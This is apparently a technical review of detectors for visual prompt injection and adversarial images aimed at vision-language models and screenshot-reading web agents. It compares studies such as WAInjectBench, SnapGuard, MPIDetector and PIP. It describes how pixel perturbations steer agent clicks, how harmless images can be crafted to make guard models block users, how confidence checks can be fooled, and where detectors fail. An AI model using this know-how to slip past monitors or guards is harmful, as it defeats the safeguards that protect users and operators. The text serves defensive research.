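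These false-positive rates are far above GPT-4o's 0.3% on WAInjectBench. The small size of the models is probably part of the reason, but larger models also raised false alarms when they read the pages as HTML text. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacks and flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which an oversensitive detector will flag. The clean pages were also copies of pages that had carried an injection, so they may not be typical of ordinary browsing.

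Chen and colleagues then trained a detector of 0.8 billion parameters on the pairs, with an extra penalty whenever it failed to score the attacked page clearly above its clean copy. On screenshots, it caught about 93% of the attacks and flagged 6.1% of the clean pages. Taking both rates together, it did better than any of the four prompted models. A model trained on matched examples can therefore outperform much larger models that are only told to look for an attack.

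The study also compared the injections that models flag with the ones they follow. Each of fifteen models received an attacked page twice, once with a request to classify it and once with the user's ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection when asked to classify the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%.

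A separate inspection would therefore have caught about three quarters of the injections that got past these models during the task. That is a strong argument for running one, if the operator can tolerate the false alarms. "Followed" is a fairly loose term here, though, because another model judged from the agent's response whether it had followed the injection. When Chen and colleagues checked in a sandbox whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only about 2% of tasks.

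### SnapGuard

Sending every screenshot to a large model is slow. In *SnapGuard*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured 14.5 seconds per image for GPT-4o, so they built a detector that doesn't question a model and takes 1.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. It combines a measurement of the pixels with a search for suspicious words. The next section covers other detectors that rely on statistics or on a model's internal activations, but SnapGuard belongs here because it was tested on the same attacks and a later study used it as a baseline.

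The pixel measurement starts from the gradient at each point, which is how sharply brightness changes there. With ‖∇x‖ for the size of the gradient, SnapGuard computes its variance over the whole screenshot:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

A page with crisp text, photographs and empty space has a high variance. Du and colleagues found that attacked images tend to have a low one, and SnapGuard flags anything below 4,450. (Their two clean examples scored about 17,000, and the two attacked ones 457 and 2,672.)

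To check the text, SnapGuard inverts the nearly white parts of the picture so that faint words on a white background stand out. It runs text recognition on both the original and the inverted version, then searches the results for phrases that request a click, a password or a change of task.

SnapGuard flagged 53% of the WebInject images, an improvement on zero, but also 14% of clean screenshots. It flagged 13% of screenshots containing Wu and colleagues' perturbed photos, no better than its rate for clean ones. Without the pixel measurement, its average detection rate across all attacks fell from 66% to 49%. When the researchers replaced the phrase list with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that judged the extracted text, detection fell to 37% and the average false-positive rate doubled to 18%.

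Du and colleagues also reran several of WAInjectBench's detectors. GPT-4o again caught none of the WebInject images. But their CLIP classifier flagged 71% of the WebInject images and 30% of clean screenshots, compared with the 2.2% and 0.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported. The papers don't explain the gap, though a different threshold could have caused it. The gap is a reason not to rely heavily on a single pair of rates for any of these detectors.

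### Telling the model what the attack looks like

*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) also asked models to look for attacks, but with much longer prompts. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6-flash, with no additional training. Each prompt contained four worked examples (two harmless queries and two attacks), each pairing an input with the answer the model should give.

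In their standard image prompt, Li and Li tell the model to act as a security researcher and check the picture step by step for hidden text and other known tricks. The model must return a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence score and an explanation. Li and Li counted "suspicious" as malicious, which raises the detection rate and should also raise the number of false alarms.

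For WebInject they wrote a different prompt, which they call visual-semantic decoupling. The idea is that a model normally reads a web page for its meaning and dismisses odd pixels as compression. The new prompt tells it to proceed in this order:

1. Ignore the meaning and scan the pixels for unnatural grain, static, and greenish or purple tints. The prompt asserts that "Real websites favor flat, clean colors" and that texture usually indicates an attack.
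2. Read the words and identify the buttons, then check whether the pixels make some area stand out where the page has no element to justify it.
3. Decide whether the mismatch looks like an attempt to control where an agent clicks or what it types.

The model does all of this in a single answer. Li and Li write that the protocol forces the model to separate the two layers, but the model receives the whole picture at once, and nothing prevents the words on the page from influencing how it judges the pixels.

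| Model | Standard attacks caught (of 2,000) | WebInject caught, standard prompt | WebInject caught, decoupling prompt (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.9% | 66.2% | 99.8% |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 96.9% | 11.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 10.2% | 67.0% |

None of the models flagged a clean image, so Li and Li report 100% precision throughout. On the standard attacks, overall accuracy was 99.28% for Gemini, 97.98% for Doubao and 91.08% for Qwen. The headline figures of 99.28% and 99.8% both come from the best of the three models, while Qwen missed a third of the WebInject images.

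The jump between the last two columns suggests that the models could perceive the perturbation, or at least some trace of it, all along, but treated it as harmless until they were told otherwise. If so, WebInject is less invisible than its reputation suggests. People can presumably see the perturbation too, since whoever wrote the prompt was able to describe its "greenish/purple tints".

But the prompt describes this particular attack. Besides the colours, it mentions hidden click coordinates, and its example of text that might not match the pixels, "Educational Excellence", reads like a phrase from one of the attacked pages. Li and Li don't report trying the decoupling prompt on any other perturbation. A version of WebInject without the tint, or a different method, might well go undetected.

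### What the clean images were

The larger problem is the clean set, which contains 1,072 images. Of these, 1,000 are photographs of people in yoga poses from the Yoga-82 dataset. The other 72 come from a collection of prompt-injection examples on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the paper doesn't describe what they show.

Li and Li chose the yoga photographs because complex poses often confuse ordinary safety filters. These photographs may be hard for a filter that looks for nudity, but they are easy for a detector of tampered web pages because they look nothing like web pages. The paper documents no clean screenshots, and even if all 72 unexplained images were screenshots, that would be very few.

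A detector could do well on this test just by separating screenshots from photographs. A rule that called every screenshot malicious and every photograph clean would have caught all 500 WebInject images without a false alarm, beating Gemini. The models did not follow this rule exactly. Doubao and Qwen let through nearly 90% of the WebInject screenshots under the standard prompt, and Qwen still let through 33% under the decoupling prompt.

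After reading that texture on a web page usually means an attack, a model may still flag any clean page with a photographic background, a colour gradient or heavy compression. Li and Li report how many more attacks their prompt caught, but their data don't show how many more clean pages it would flag.

Their other results give reason to doubt the zero false-alarm rate. On text, where some of the clean examples came from the same kinds of web content as the attacks, Gemini and Qwen each flagged 30 of 120 clean samples, or 25%. A keyword filter that Li and Li ran for comparison, which checks words extracted from the image against a blacklist, also raised no false alarms on the 1,072 clean images. The clean images are therefore too easy to show whether one detector raises fewer false alarms than another.

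Li and Li make a similar comparison with SnapGuard and report that it flagged every clean image. The published accuracy of 65.1% is consistent with this, since a detector that flagged all 2,000 attacks and all 1,072 clean images would get that score. Li and Li describe the clean images as web screenshots, but most are yoga photographs. Their version of SnapGuard also differs from the published one by using two other measures of pixel noise with fixed thresholds and leaving out the text search. Du and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 14% on real clean screenshots.

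The attack counts are also inconsistent. Li and Li say that the 2,000 standard attacks and the 500 WebInject images all come from WAInjectBench and do not overlap. But WAInjectBench has only 2,022 attacked images, and 500 of those are from WebInject, which leaves 1,522 for the standard set. The 2,000 can't include many WebInject images, because with the same prompt Doubao missed only 62 of the 2,000 but 441 of the 500. Li and Li may have counted some images twice or taken some from another source.

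The missing test would be easy to run because WAInjectBench includes screenshots of 361 clean web pages, each captured once with and once without the numbered boxes that some agents use. The WebInject screenshots have no boxes, so the 361 plain captures are a natural comparison. Running the decoupling prompt on them would largely settle whether the 99.8% is real detection.

### How many alarms would be real

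Suppose the 99.8% detection rate is correct and, as before, one screenshot in 10,000 carries an attack. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a million screenshots would produce about 100 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

A test with zero false alarms only puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n clean images is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, about 3/n. For the standard prompt, which Li and Li tested on 1,072 clean images, the limit is 0.28%. They tested the decoupling prompt, which produced the 99.8%, on only 500 of those images, so its limit is 0.6%.

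| False-positive rate | Basis | False alarms per million screenshots | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumed | about 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.6% | Upper limit after none in 500 | about 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.28% | Upper limit after none in 1,072 | about 2,800 | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | Needed for half to be real | about 100 | 50% |

To support a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a researcher would need to test about 30,000 clean screenshots without a false alarm. Even the limits in the table favor MPIDetector, because they apply only to images like those in the test. If all 72 unexplained images were clean screenshots, the upper limit for screenshots would be about 4%.

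The detectors that researchers did test on clean screenshots do worse in this calculation. Chen and colleagues' trained detector has a 93% detection rate and a 6.1% false positive rate, so about one in 650 of its alarms would be real. For SnapGuard, facing only WebInject, the figure would be about one in 2,600.

The figure of one attack in 10,000 is an assumption. Chen and colleagues report data from real use, though not the attack rate. A classifier in a deployed browser agent flagged about 603,000 pages over roughly a year. The researchers added other pages that matched a list of suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and had three large models vote on the remaining pages. The models confirmed an injection on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been real.

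A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. With a 1% false positive rate, an alarm raises the chance that a screenshot is hostile from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That justifies a slower, more careful check, or a step like Anthropic's, where the agent verifies that an instruction came from the user. The agent shouldn't halt the task and call the user at each alarm, because the user would soon learn to dismiss the warning.

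### Harmless images that set off the alarm

An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, perturbed harmless everyday photographs so that guard models would flag them as unsafe. A guard model is a safety layer that screens a user's picture and request for things like violence or sexual content before the main model receives them. In the researchers' scenario, an attacker, perhaps a competing company, posts such pictures online. When people download them and use them in ordinary requests, the guard model blocks the requests, so the attacker can deny people service without breaking into anything.

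Users will each type something different, and a perturbation computed for particular requests tends to fail on others. Shi and colleagues instead made the guard model's internal representation of the picture resemble its representation of many different unsafe pictures, so that the verdict depended less on the text. They tested this on 100 clean photographs from each of two collections. For each photograph, a language model wrote ten realistic requests, such as removing the background or writing a story about the scene. The table gives the share of harmless inputs that each guard model flagged, as a range over the two collections.

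| Guard model | Clean photographs | Perturbed, ε = 8/255 | Perturbed, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0% | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0–0.1% | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 0% | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 0.1–0.4% | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

(The near-zero rates for clean photographs are partly by design, since the researchers discarded photographs and requests that already triggered an alarm.)

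An attacker can also choose which category of harm the model reports. When Shi and colleagues targeted a specific category, Llama Guard labelled harmless pictures as violent crime in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. A service that suspends accounts based on these labels could punish someone for uploading a harmless picture.

These were white-box attacks, which are realistic for the four guard models in the study because anyone can download their weights. A perturbation computed for one of them fooled the others in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage for a competitor, whose own guard model would be unaffected. The low transfer rate in this study also gives little reason to expect the attack to work on a detector whose weights the attacker can't obtain.

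Shi and colleagues tested three simple countermeasures that process the image before it reaches the guard model. At ε = 8/255, the attack on Llama Guard succeeded in 78.4% of cases with no processing, 71.2% with JPEG compression, 67.0% with Gaussian blur and 61.4% with average smoothing. None of these would restore a usable service, and Shi and colleagues don't report how much the processing weakens the guard model's ability to recognise pictures that really are unsafe.

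The low transfer between models suggests another countermeasure, which they did not test. An operator could run two guard models with different visual encoders and block a request only if both flag it. Most of the induced alarms would then disappear, at least until an attacker computed a perturbation for both models at once. But the operator would also miss any unsafe picture that only one model flagged. When Liu and colleagues required a majority of their five image detectors to flag an injection, false alarms fell to zero, but the average detection rate also fell, to 1.2%.

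Shi and colleagues attacked filters for harmful content, and no one has published a comparable test of the injection detectors in this section. Some of these detectors may be easier to trigger than the filters. MPIDetector's plain-English prompt describes greenish grain on a web page as a sign of attack, so a prankster might not need the model's weights, or any computation, to get an innocent page flagged by adding such grain.

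## What do dedicated detectors measure?

A detector can compute a score from how a model reacts to a picture, without asking the model about it, and flag any picture whose score passes a threshold. Some detectors alter the picture slightly and check whether the model's output changes. Others compare the picture with text descriptions or read the model's internal activity. All of these methods look for side effects of an adversarial perturbation. Researchers mostly test them on photographs, where they often catch more than 90% of attacks. There is very little evidence about screenshots.

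### Whether the output survives a small change

An attacker usually tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so a slight change to the picture may undo it. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector for image classifiers based on this idea. Xu and colleagues argue that pictures contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers more ways to alter them. Their detector can "squeeze" out some of that detail by reducing each colour from 256 levels to 32, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or averaging similar patches of the picture.

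The classifier then processes the original and the squeezed copies. Each time it produces g, a list of probabilities with one entry per category. The detector's score is the largest difference between the original's list and any squeezed copy's list:

score(x) = max ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If squeezing moves 90% of the probability from one category to another, the score is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean pictures scored above it. Setting it this way requires no examples of attacks.

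On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the detector caught 85.9% of successful attacks and flagged 8.3% of clean pictures. The figures were 84.5% and 4.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and 98.2% and 4.0% on handwritten digits. The detector did worst against two of the oldest attacks, catching only 21% of one and 55% of the other on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes, which squeezing doesn't remove, so a stronger perturbation isn't always easier to detect.

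Another test, run only on handwritten digits, used an attacker who knew about the detector. With no limit on the pixel changes, the attacker fooled both the classifier and the detector in 68% of cases, often with digits that a person could no longer read. With changes limited to 30% of the brightness range, the attacker succeeded in 1% of cases.

A VLM answers in sentences, so there may be no list of category probabilities to compare. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which also appeared in the WAInjectBench results above, instead compares the VLM's answers to four to eight altered variants of each input. The method relies on the assumption that alterations disrupt an attack more easily than an ordinary request. It classified 82.9% of image inputs correctly, counting both attacks caught and harmless inputs passed. The attacks had worked on MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. Each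 variant requires another full query, and the developers advise retuning the detector for each system.

In WAInjectBench, JailGuard flagged attacked screenshots hardly more often than clean ones. This is unsurprising for pop-ups and hostile messages, because written instructions remain readable after a slight blur. WebInject's perturbation should be more fragile, but it was computed for a particular agent's model. If JailGuard runs on a different model, the perturbation may never have affected that model's answers, so JailGuard would have no change to detect. A consistency check probably has to run on the model the attacker is targeting.

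### Where the picture sits among descriptions

CLIP converts pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space and places a picture near sentences that describe it. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To change CLIP's best match for a picture, an attacker has to move the picture's vector, which also changes its similarity to many other sentences, including ones the attacker never considered.

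Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use this side effect. Their detector works as follows:

1. CLIP compares the picture with 70 general prompts in seven categories (animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants).
2. The detector summarises the similarities in each category by their total, average, spread and maximum, which gives 28 numbers.
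3. It adds 15 other measurements. Some record how far the similarities are from those of clean pictures, and others how much they move when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or changed in contrast.
4. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, converts the 43 numbers into a score.

One of the 15 measurements checks whether related prompts get similar results:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

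Here sᵢ is the picture's similarity to prompt i, and Aᵢⱼ is above zero only for pairs of prompts with related meanings. The sum runs over all pairs, so E is large when a picture matches one prompt but not another that means nearly the same thing.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far mostly report AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. Across 45 combinations of image dataset, CLIP version and attack, AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95% when the detector was trained on the same kind of attack. When it was trained on only one kind, its AUC on the other four was still at least 90.1%.

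AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give a false-positive rate for just one combination, where the detector had an AUC of 98.7% and caught 92.9% of attacks while flagging 5% of clean pictures. A reduced version that used only the category summaries had an AUC four points lower (94.7%), but its detection rate was almost 19 points lower (74.1%) at the same false-positive rate. If one picture in 10,000 carried an attack, even the full version would raise about 540 false alarms for every attack it caught.

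Adding measurements of the reaction to small image shifts and blurs improved the reduced version more than adding any other group of measurements, raising its detection rate to 88.3%. So a good part of the signal is again consistency when the image changes, this time in CLIP's vectors.

A much simpler check uses only CLIP's confidence in its top category. On STL-10, another photograph collection, this check had an AUC of 58% to 91%, while the response profile had at least 95%. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the simple check did better in 6 of 15 combinations. The simple check takes about 6 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre GPU. The response profile takes about 29 because CLIP has to process the original and three altered copies.

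The response profile did considerably worse when the attacker also optimised against the detector. Its average AUC over three attacks was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. It still beat four detectors that use distances between CLIP's vectors, none of which averaged above 75.2%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate for this test, but it would probably be low, judging by the reduced version above.

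*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes another CLIP-based detector, which protects a separate image classifier without needing access to it. The detector compares each picture with ten prompts that describe tampering, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with unnatural texture". It first runs 200 clean pictures through CLIP, puts the similarities for each prompt on a common scale, and finds v, the weights that make the weighted sum of the ten similarities vary most across the clean pictures. A new picture's score is s = u · v, where u contains its ten rescaled similarities.

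Detection takes about 9 milliseconds per picture on a consumer graphics card. Across four classifiers, AUC ranged from 83% to nearly 100% for attacks whose perturbations look like random noise. For two other attacks, CW and DeepFool, it was only 63% to 86%. Krakover and colleagues found that these two mostly change pixels along edges in the picture, and CLIP seems to react less to these changes than to noise. They report no false-positive rates, so their results don't show how many clean pictures the detector would flag at a usable threshold.

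The detector computes its scoring weights from clean pictures alone, but Krakover and colleagues used attacked pictures to design it. They chose the prompts by hand, based on how well each separated clean pictures from attacked ones. The wording matters a lot, since "An image with noise" works and "A noisy image" doesn't. They also compared four ways of combining the ten similarities. The winning method's scores in that comparison match the main results for one of the four classifiers to two decimal places, so the team may have chosen the method on the same pictures they used for the final test. Any boost to the results would be small, because the runner-up's average was less than a point lower.

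### What happens inside the model

If an operator has the model's weights, a detector can also read the model's internal activity. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask a VLM an irrelevant question about the picture, such as "Is there a clock?", and ignore the answer. They record the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Their main test model, InstructBLIP, has 32 layers and reduces every picture to 32 visual tokens. They keep only the largest weight for each token in each layer, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers for the first word of the answer.

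For yes-or-no questions, these numbers form much the same pattern from one clean photograph to the next, so an attacked picture stands out. Questions about quantities and open-ended questions produce less regular patterns. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the patterns from 5,000 clean photographs and attacked copies of them. The difference is so marked that a rule using only two of the 1,024 numbers caught 90% of attacks, though it also flagged 15% of clean pictures. (The false-positive rates for PIP follow from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report.)

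The full detector caught 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures on COCO, the source of its training photographs. On ImageNet, it caught 93.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. It also caught at least 98% of 200 pictures other researchers made to fool commercial chatbots, while flagging 4% to 11% of the clean originals, depending on the model. PIP adds one short question per picture.

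Zhang and colleagues attribute the 10% false-alarm rate to attacks that differ from those in training. But if the detector stays the same, a different attack can't change this rate, because false alarms come from unaltered pictures. The rate seems to depend instead on the source of the photographs. In nearly all of their results, it is about 1% for COCO and 10% for ImageNet, whatever the attack. One COCO result also shows 10%, but all its figures match those in the corresponding ImageNet result, so it may be a copying error.

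Requiring an alarm on three different questions lowered the false-positive rate on ImageNet to 5.7% and the detection rate to 90.3%. But if switching from one collection of photographs to another can raise the false-positive rate tenfold, a detector trained on photographs could do far worse on screenshots.

Another approach is to look for a mismatch between a model's layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared each clean picture with an altered copy, layer by layer, in image classifiers. When the change was harmless, such as a flip or crop, the gap between the two usually grew no faster than expected. When the change was an attack, the gap tended to jump at one or two layers. At least one jump exceeded the normal range in 87.5% of attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of harmless pairs.

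A working detector never has the clean copy, so Yun and colleagues look for signs of the jump in a single picture. They train small networks on clean pictures to reconstruct the output of earlier layers from the output of the last one. For layer k, the reconstruction error is

eₖ(x) = ‖zₖ(x) − Rₖ(z_L(x))‖²

where zₖ is that layer's output, z_L is the last layer's output and Rₖ is the reconstruction network. Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to the early layers but like a truck to the last one. A network that tries to recover the early layers from "truck" will do badly. The recovery score is higher when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

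This test can't cover the final prediction, because no later layer exists to reconstruct it from. For that, the detector applies a few mild transformations to the picture and measures how much the prediction changes relative to the change in the internal layers. It then converts both scores to a standard scale, based on how unusual each would be for a clean picture, and adds their squares:

total = (recovery score)² + (prediction score)²

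Because deviations from normal are squared, a score far below normal raises an alarm just as one far above it does. On ImageNet, the combined detector had AUCs of 97.6%, 99.99% and 91.2% against three attacks. The added networks have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the small CIFAR-10 classifier they protected.

The detector was set to flag 5% of clean pictures and flagged 5.6% of new clean ones. It flagged too many when the clean pictures changed substantially, but resetting the threshold using the new kind of picture brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. An operator could reset PIP's threshold the same way, but would need many clean screenshots to do so for an agent.

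### Photographs and screenshots

Most of these detectors have never faced the kind of attack a screenshot agent would encounter. This table lists what researchers tested them on and how many clean pictures they flagged:

| Detector | Model under attack | Pictures | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Image classifiers | Digits and photographs | 4.0–8.3% |
| JailGuard | Generative VLM | Screenshots, in WAInjectBench | 5.0% |
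| Response profiles | CLIP | Photographs | 5%, set in advance |
| Ten tampering prompts | Image classifiers | Photographs | Not reported |
| PIP | Generative VLMs | Photographs | 1–11% |
| Layer inconsistency | Image classifiers | Photographs | 5.6% |

(The JailGuard row combines two studies, since its developers collected attacks on MiniGPT-4 and WAInjectBench supplied the screenshots.)

Only JailGuard and PIP were built for models that write answers. Only JailGuard has results on screenshots, and those results are poor. PIP's results come from two older models, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. Newer VLMs often use many more visual tokens and might not show the regular attention pattern that PIP depends on.

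Screenshots could be harder for all of these methods. A page with small text has sharp edges everywhere, so blurring or reducing colours may change a model's reading of a clean page as much as its reading of an attacked one. General prompts about animals and food are also of little use for checking a login form. Prompts and clean examples chosen for screens may solve these problems, but that would need testing.

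These detectors wouldn't help much against readable instructions, such as a pop-up that tells an agent to upload a file. The pop-up doesn't rely on fragile pixel values, and CLIP and the VLM both recognize it correctly, so the detectors may have nothing unusual to measure.

### Corrupted inside, correct outside

A detector may also correctly flag a perturbed picture even when the perturbation did no harm. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues studied such cases in *Corrupted but Correct* (2026), using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. They perturbed 200 COCO photographs by up to 16/255, trying to make the model caption each one "A coconut." They then sorted the pictures by how well the attack had worked on the visual encoder and whether "coconut" appeared in the caption.

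The attack worked fully on 38 pictures. In 9 others, it reached its goal in the encoder but the word never appeared. In the remaining 153, it fell short of its goal in the encoder. Arokiaraj and colleagues describe captions from failed attacks as almost unchanged but don't report an accuracy score for them.

They traced the attack's progress with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal vectors into a ranking of the words they most resemble. Just after the projector, where the visual tokens enter the language model, "coconut" had moved up an average of 5,724 places in the 38 susceptible pictures, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000, and 3,619 places in a sample of 50 resistant ones. By the last layer, it was still 3,754 places higher than normal in the susceptible pictures but 1,580 places lower in the resistant ones.

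Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder about equally in every case, and that the language model then amplifies or suppresses the false signal. But "about equally" overstates the similarity, since the shift was more than 50% larger in the susceptible pictures than in the others. The evidence is also correlational and covers one model and one target caption.

They also report that once the model has written "A", the word "coconut" ranks exactly 3,488th for all 200 photographs, clean or attacked. This looks like a measurement problem, because a model using the picture should rank the word differently for a bowl of fruit and a train. The picture may have been missing from that measurement. The logit-lens results after the projector vary between pictures, so they don't appear to have the same fault.

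If the main finding holds, a perfect detector of perturbations would have flagged all 200 photographs, although the attack fully succeeded on only 38. The other 162 had also been tampered with, but blocking them would mostly deny users an acceptable answer. Blocking them might still be justified for an agent with access to a bank account, because even a failed attack reveals that someone is trying. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about online services, where an attacker may try many pictures before one works and an early alarm could stop the search.

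The detectors differ in how well they separate successful attacks from failed ones. Feature squeezing caught 85% to 98% of successful attacks but only 20% to 25% of failed ones, because it measures a change in the output, and failed attacks don't change the output much. The ten tampering prompts can't make this distinction, since CLIP receives no information about whether the separate classifier was fooled. PIP uses the model's attention for a question about clocks, which doesn't reveal how the model would answer the user's question. These differences make detection rates hard to compare across studies, because the rates for feature squeezing count only successful attacks, while PIP's count every attacked picture.

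Arokiaraj and colleagues suggest placing a detector between the projector and the language model to predict which corrupted pictures will change the answer. A simple classifier trained on the vectors at that point separated susceptible pictures from resistant ones with an AUC of 85.8%. But they acknowledge that some of this performance may come from how they sorted the pictures into those two groups, which relied partly on a measure computed from the same vectors.

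## Does a stronger perturbation make an image easier to flag?

It depends on what makes the perturbation stronger. If the attacker changes the pixels more, people and some detectors notice more often. But an attacker can also make a perturbation more effective without making it larger, and then it may be no easier to detect. Larger changes also help the attacker against some defences, because a blur or a trained filter no longer removes them.

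### Three ways to strengthen an attack

An attacker can strengthen an attack by raising the perturbation budget, which lets each pixel change more and so allows more visible change. They can also use more computation to search for a better set of changes within the same budget, or aim for a more difficult result, such as an exact command rather than any wrong answer, but neither of these allows more visible change.

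More computation alone can make an attack much stronger. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, attacked a classifier that labelled 95.8% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. With a budget of 8/255, a single-step attack cut this to 27.6%, and a 50-step attack with the same budget cut it to 0.1%.

The weaker, single-step attack is probably more visible than the stronger, multi-step one. It moves almost every pixel up or down by the full 8, while the multi-step attack can leave some pixels closer to their original values.

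*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack with a more difficult goal, also at 8/255. Some systems accept a VLM's answer only if the model seems confident, and otherwise pass the question to a person. The attack perturbs images so that the answer stays exactly the same but the model's confidence falls when the answer is correct and rises when it is wrong.

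They tested four VLMs on three sets of questions, using seven confidence measures. On clean images, a correct answer typically received a higher confidence score than a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time. Under attack, this fell to 9% or less. An attacker who didn't know which answers were correct lowered the figure less, to between 26% and 46% on the two measures tested this way.

One confidence check was set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean pictures. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The attacks were white-box, but their pixel limit was no looser than for the simple mislabelling attacks above. They left the answer unchanged, so a detector that looked for a change in the answer would miss them.

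### Measuring how much a picture has changed

Researchers use three common measures to compare an altered picture with the original. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1 / RMSE)

where RMSE is the root mean square error, a kind of average change per pixel. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the RMSE can't exceed ε either, so the budget sets a minimum:

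lowest PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/ε)

The minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is about 30 dB for a budget of 8/255, 24 dB for 16/255 and 18 dB for 32/255. Each doubling of the budget lowers the minimum by 6 dB. An attack reaches the minimum only if it changes every pixel by the full budget.

PSNR also depends on how much of the image the researcher measures. Suppose an attacker alters a product thumbnail by the full 16/255, and the thumbnail covers 5% of the screenshot. The PSNR is 24 dB for the thumbnail but 37 dB for the whole screenshot, for the same noise. Reporting only the second figure would make the perturbation seem much weaker than it is in the thumbnail.

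The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time and averages the results. It is 1 for identical pictures. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered picture,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is how much the brightness varies within it, and σₓᵧ is how closely the two windows vary together. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are small. For brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

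Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a neural network trained on images and measures how far apart the network's internal representations of them are, with weights chosen to match people's judgements of similarity. A lower score means a closer match.

### Why noise shows on plain backgrounds

PSNR takes no account of what the picture shows, but SSIM does. The following invented examples all change every pixel by 8:

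| Window | Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy texture (standard deviation of 50) | Random noise, up or down | 30 dB | 0.99 |
| Plain grey | Random noise, up or down | 30 dB | 0.48 |
| Plain grey | Every pixel slightly darker | 30 dB | 1.00 |

The noise adds little to the variation already in the textured window, but it is the only pattern in the plain window, which had no variation before. Darkening the whole window adds no pattern and barely changes SSIM.

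Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, saw the same effect in real photographs. Their perturbations are meant to stop a VLM from recognising a chosen object, such as something private, while still letting it describe the rest of the picture. They found the noise easier to see in flat or uniform regions than in highly textured ones, though they judged this from sample pictures and did not test it with viewers.

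Still, both the observation and the arithmetic suggest that noise should stand out on a screen, where white panels, solid buttons and empty margins take up much of the space. An attack such as WebInject, which perturbs the web page itself, has few textured areas where its noise would be hard to see. This gives some support to Li and Li, who told models in their detection prompt to treat grain on a web page as suspicious.

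Attackers who control only one picture on the page don't have this problem, because the picture's texture helps hide the noise. A detector that looked for noise only in the plain parts of a screen would miss attacks such as WebMirage.

### What published quality scores can tell you

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also measured image quality at different perturbation limits. They attacked two older VLMs, each with limits of 20/255 and 51/255 and with no limit. The table shows how often the model could still find the object that the attack was meant to hide.

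| Model | Limit per pixel | Object still found | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-T5 | 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
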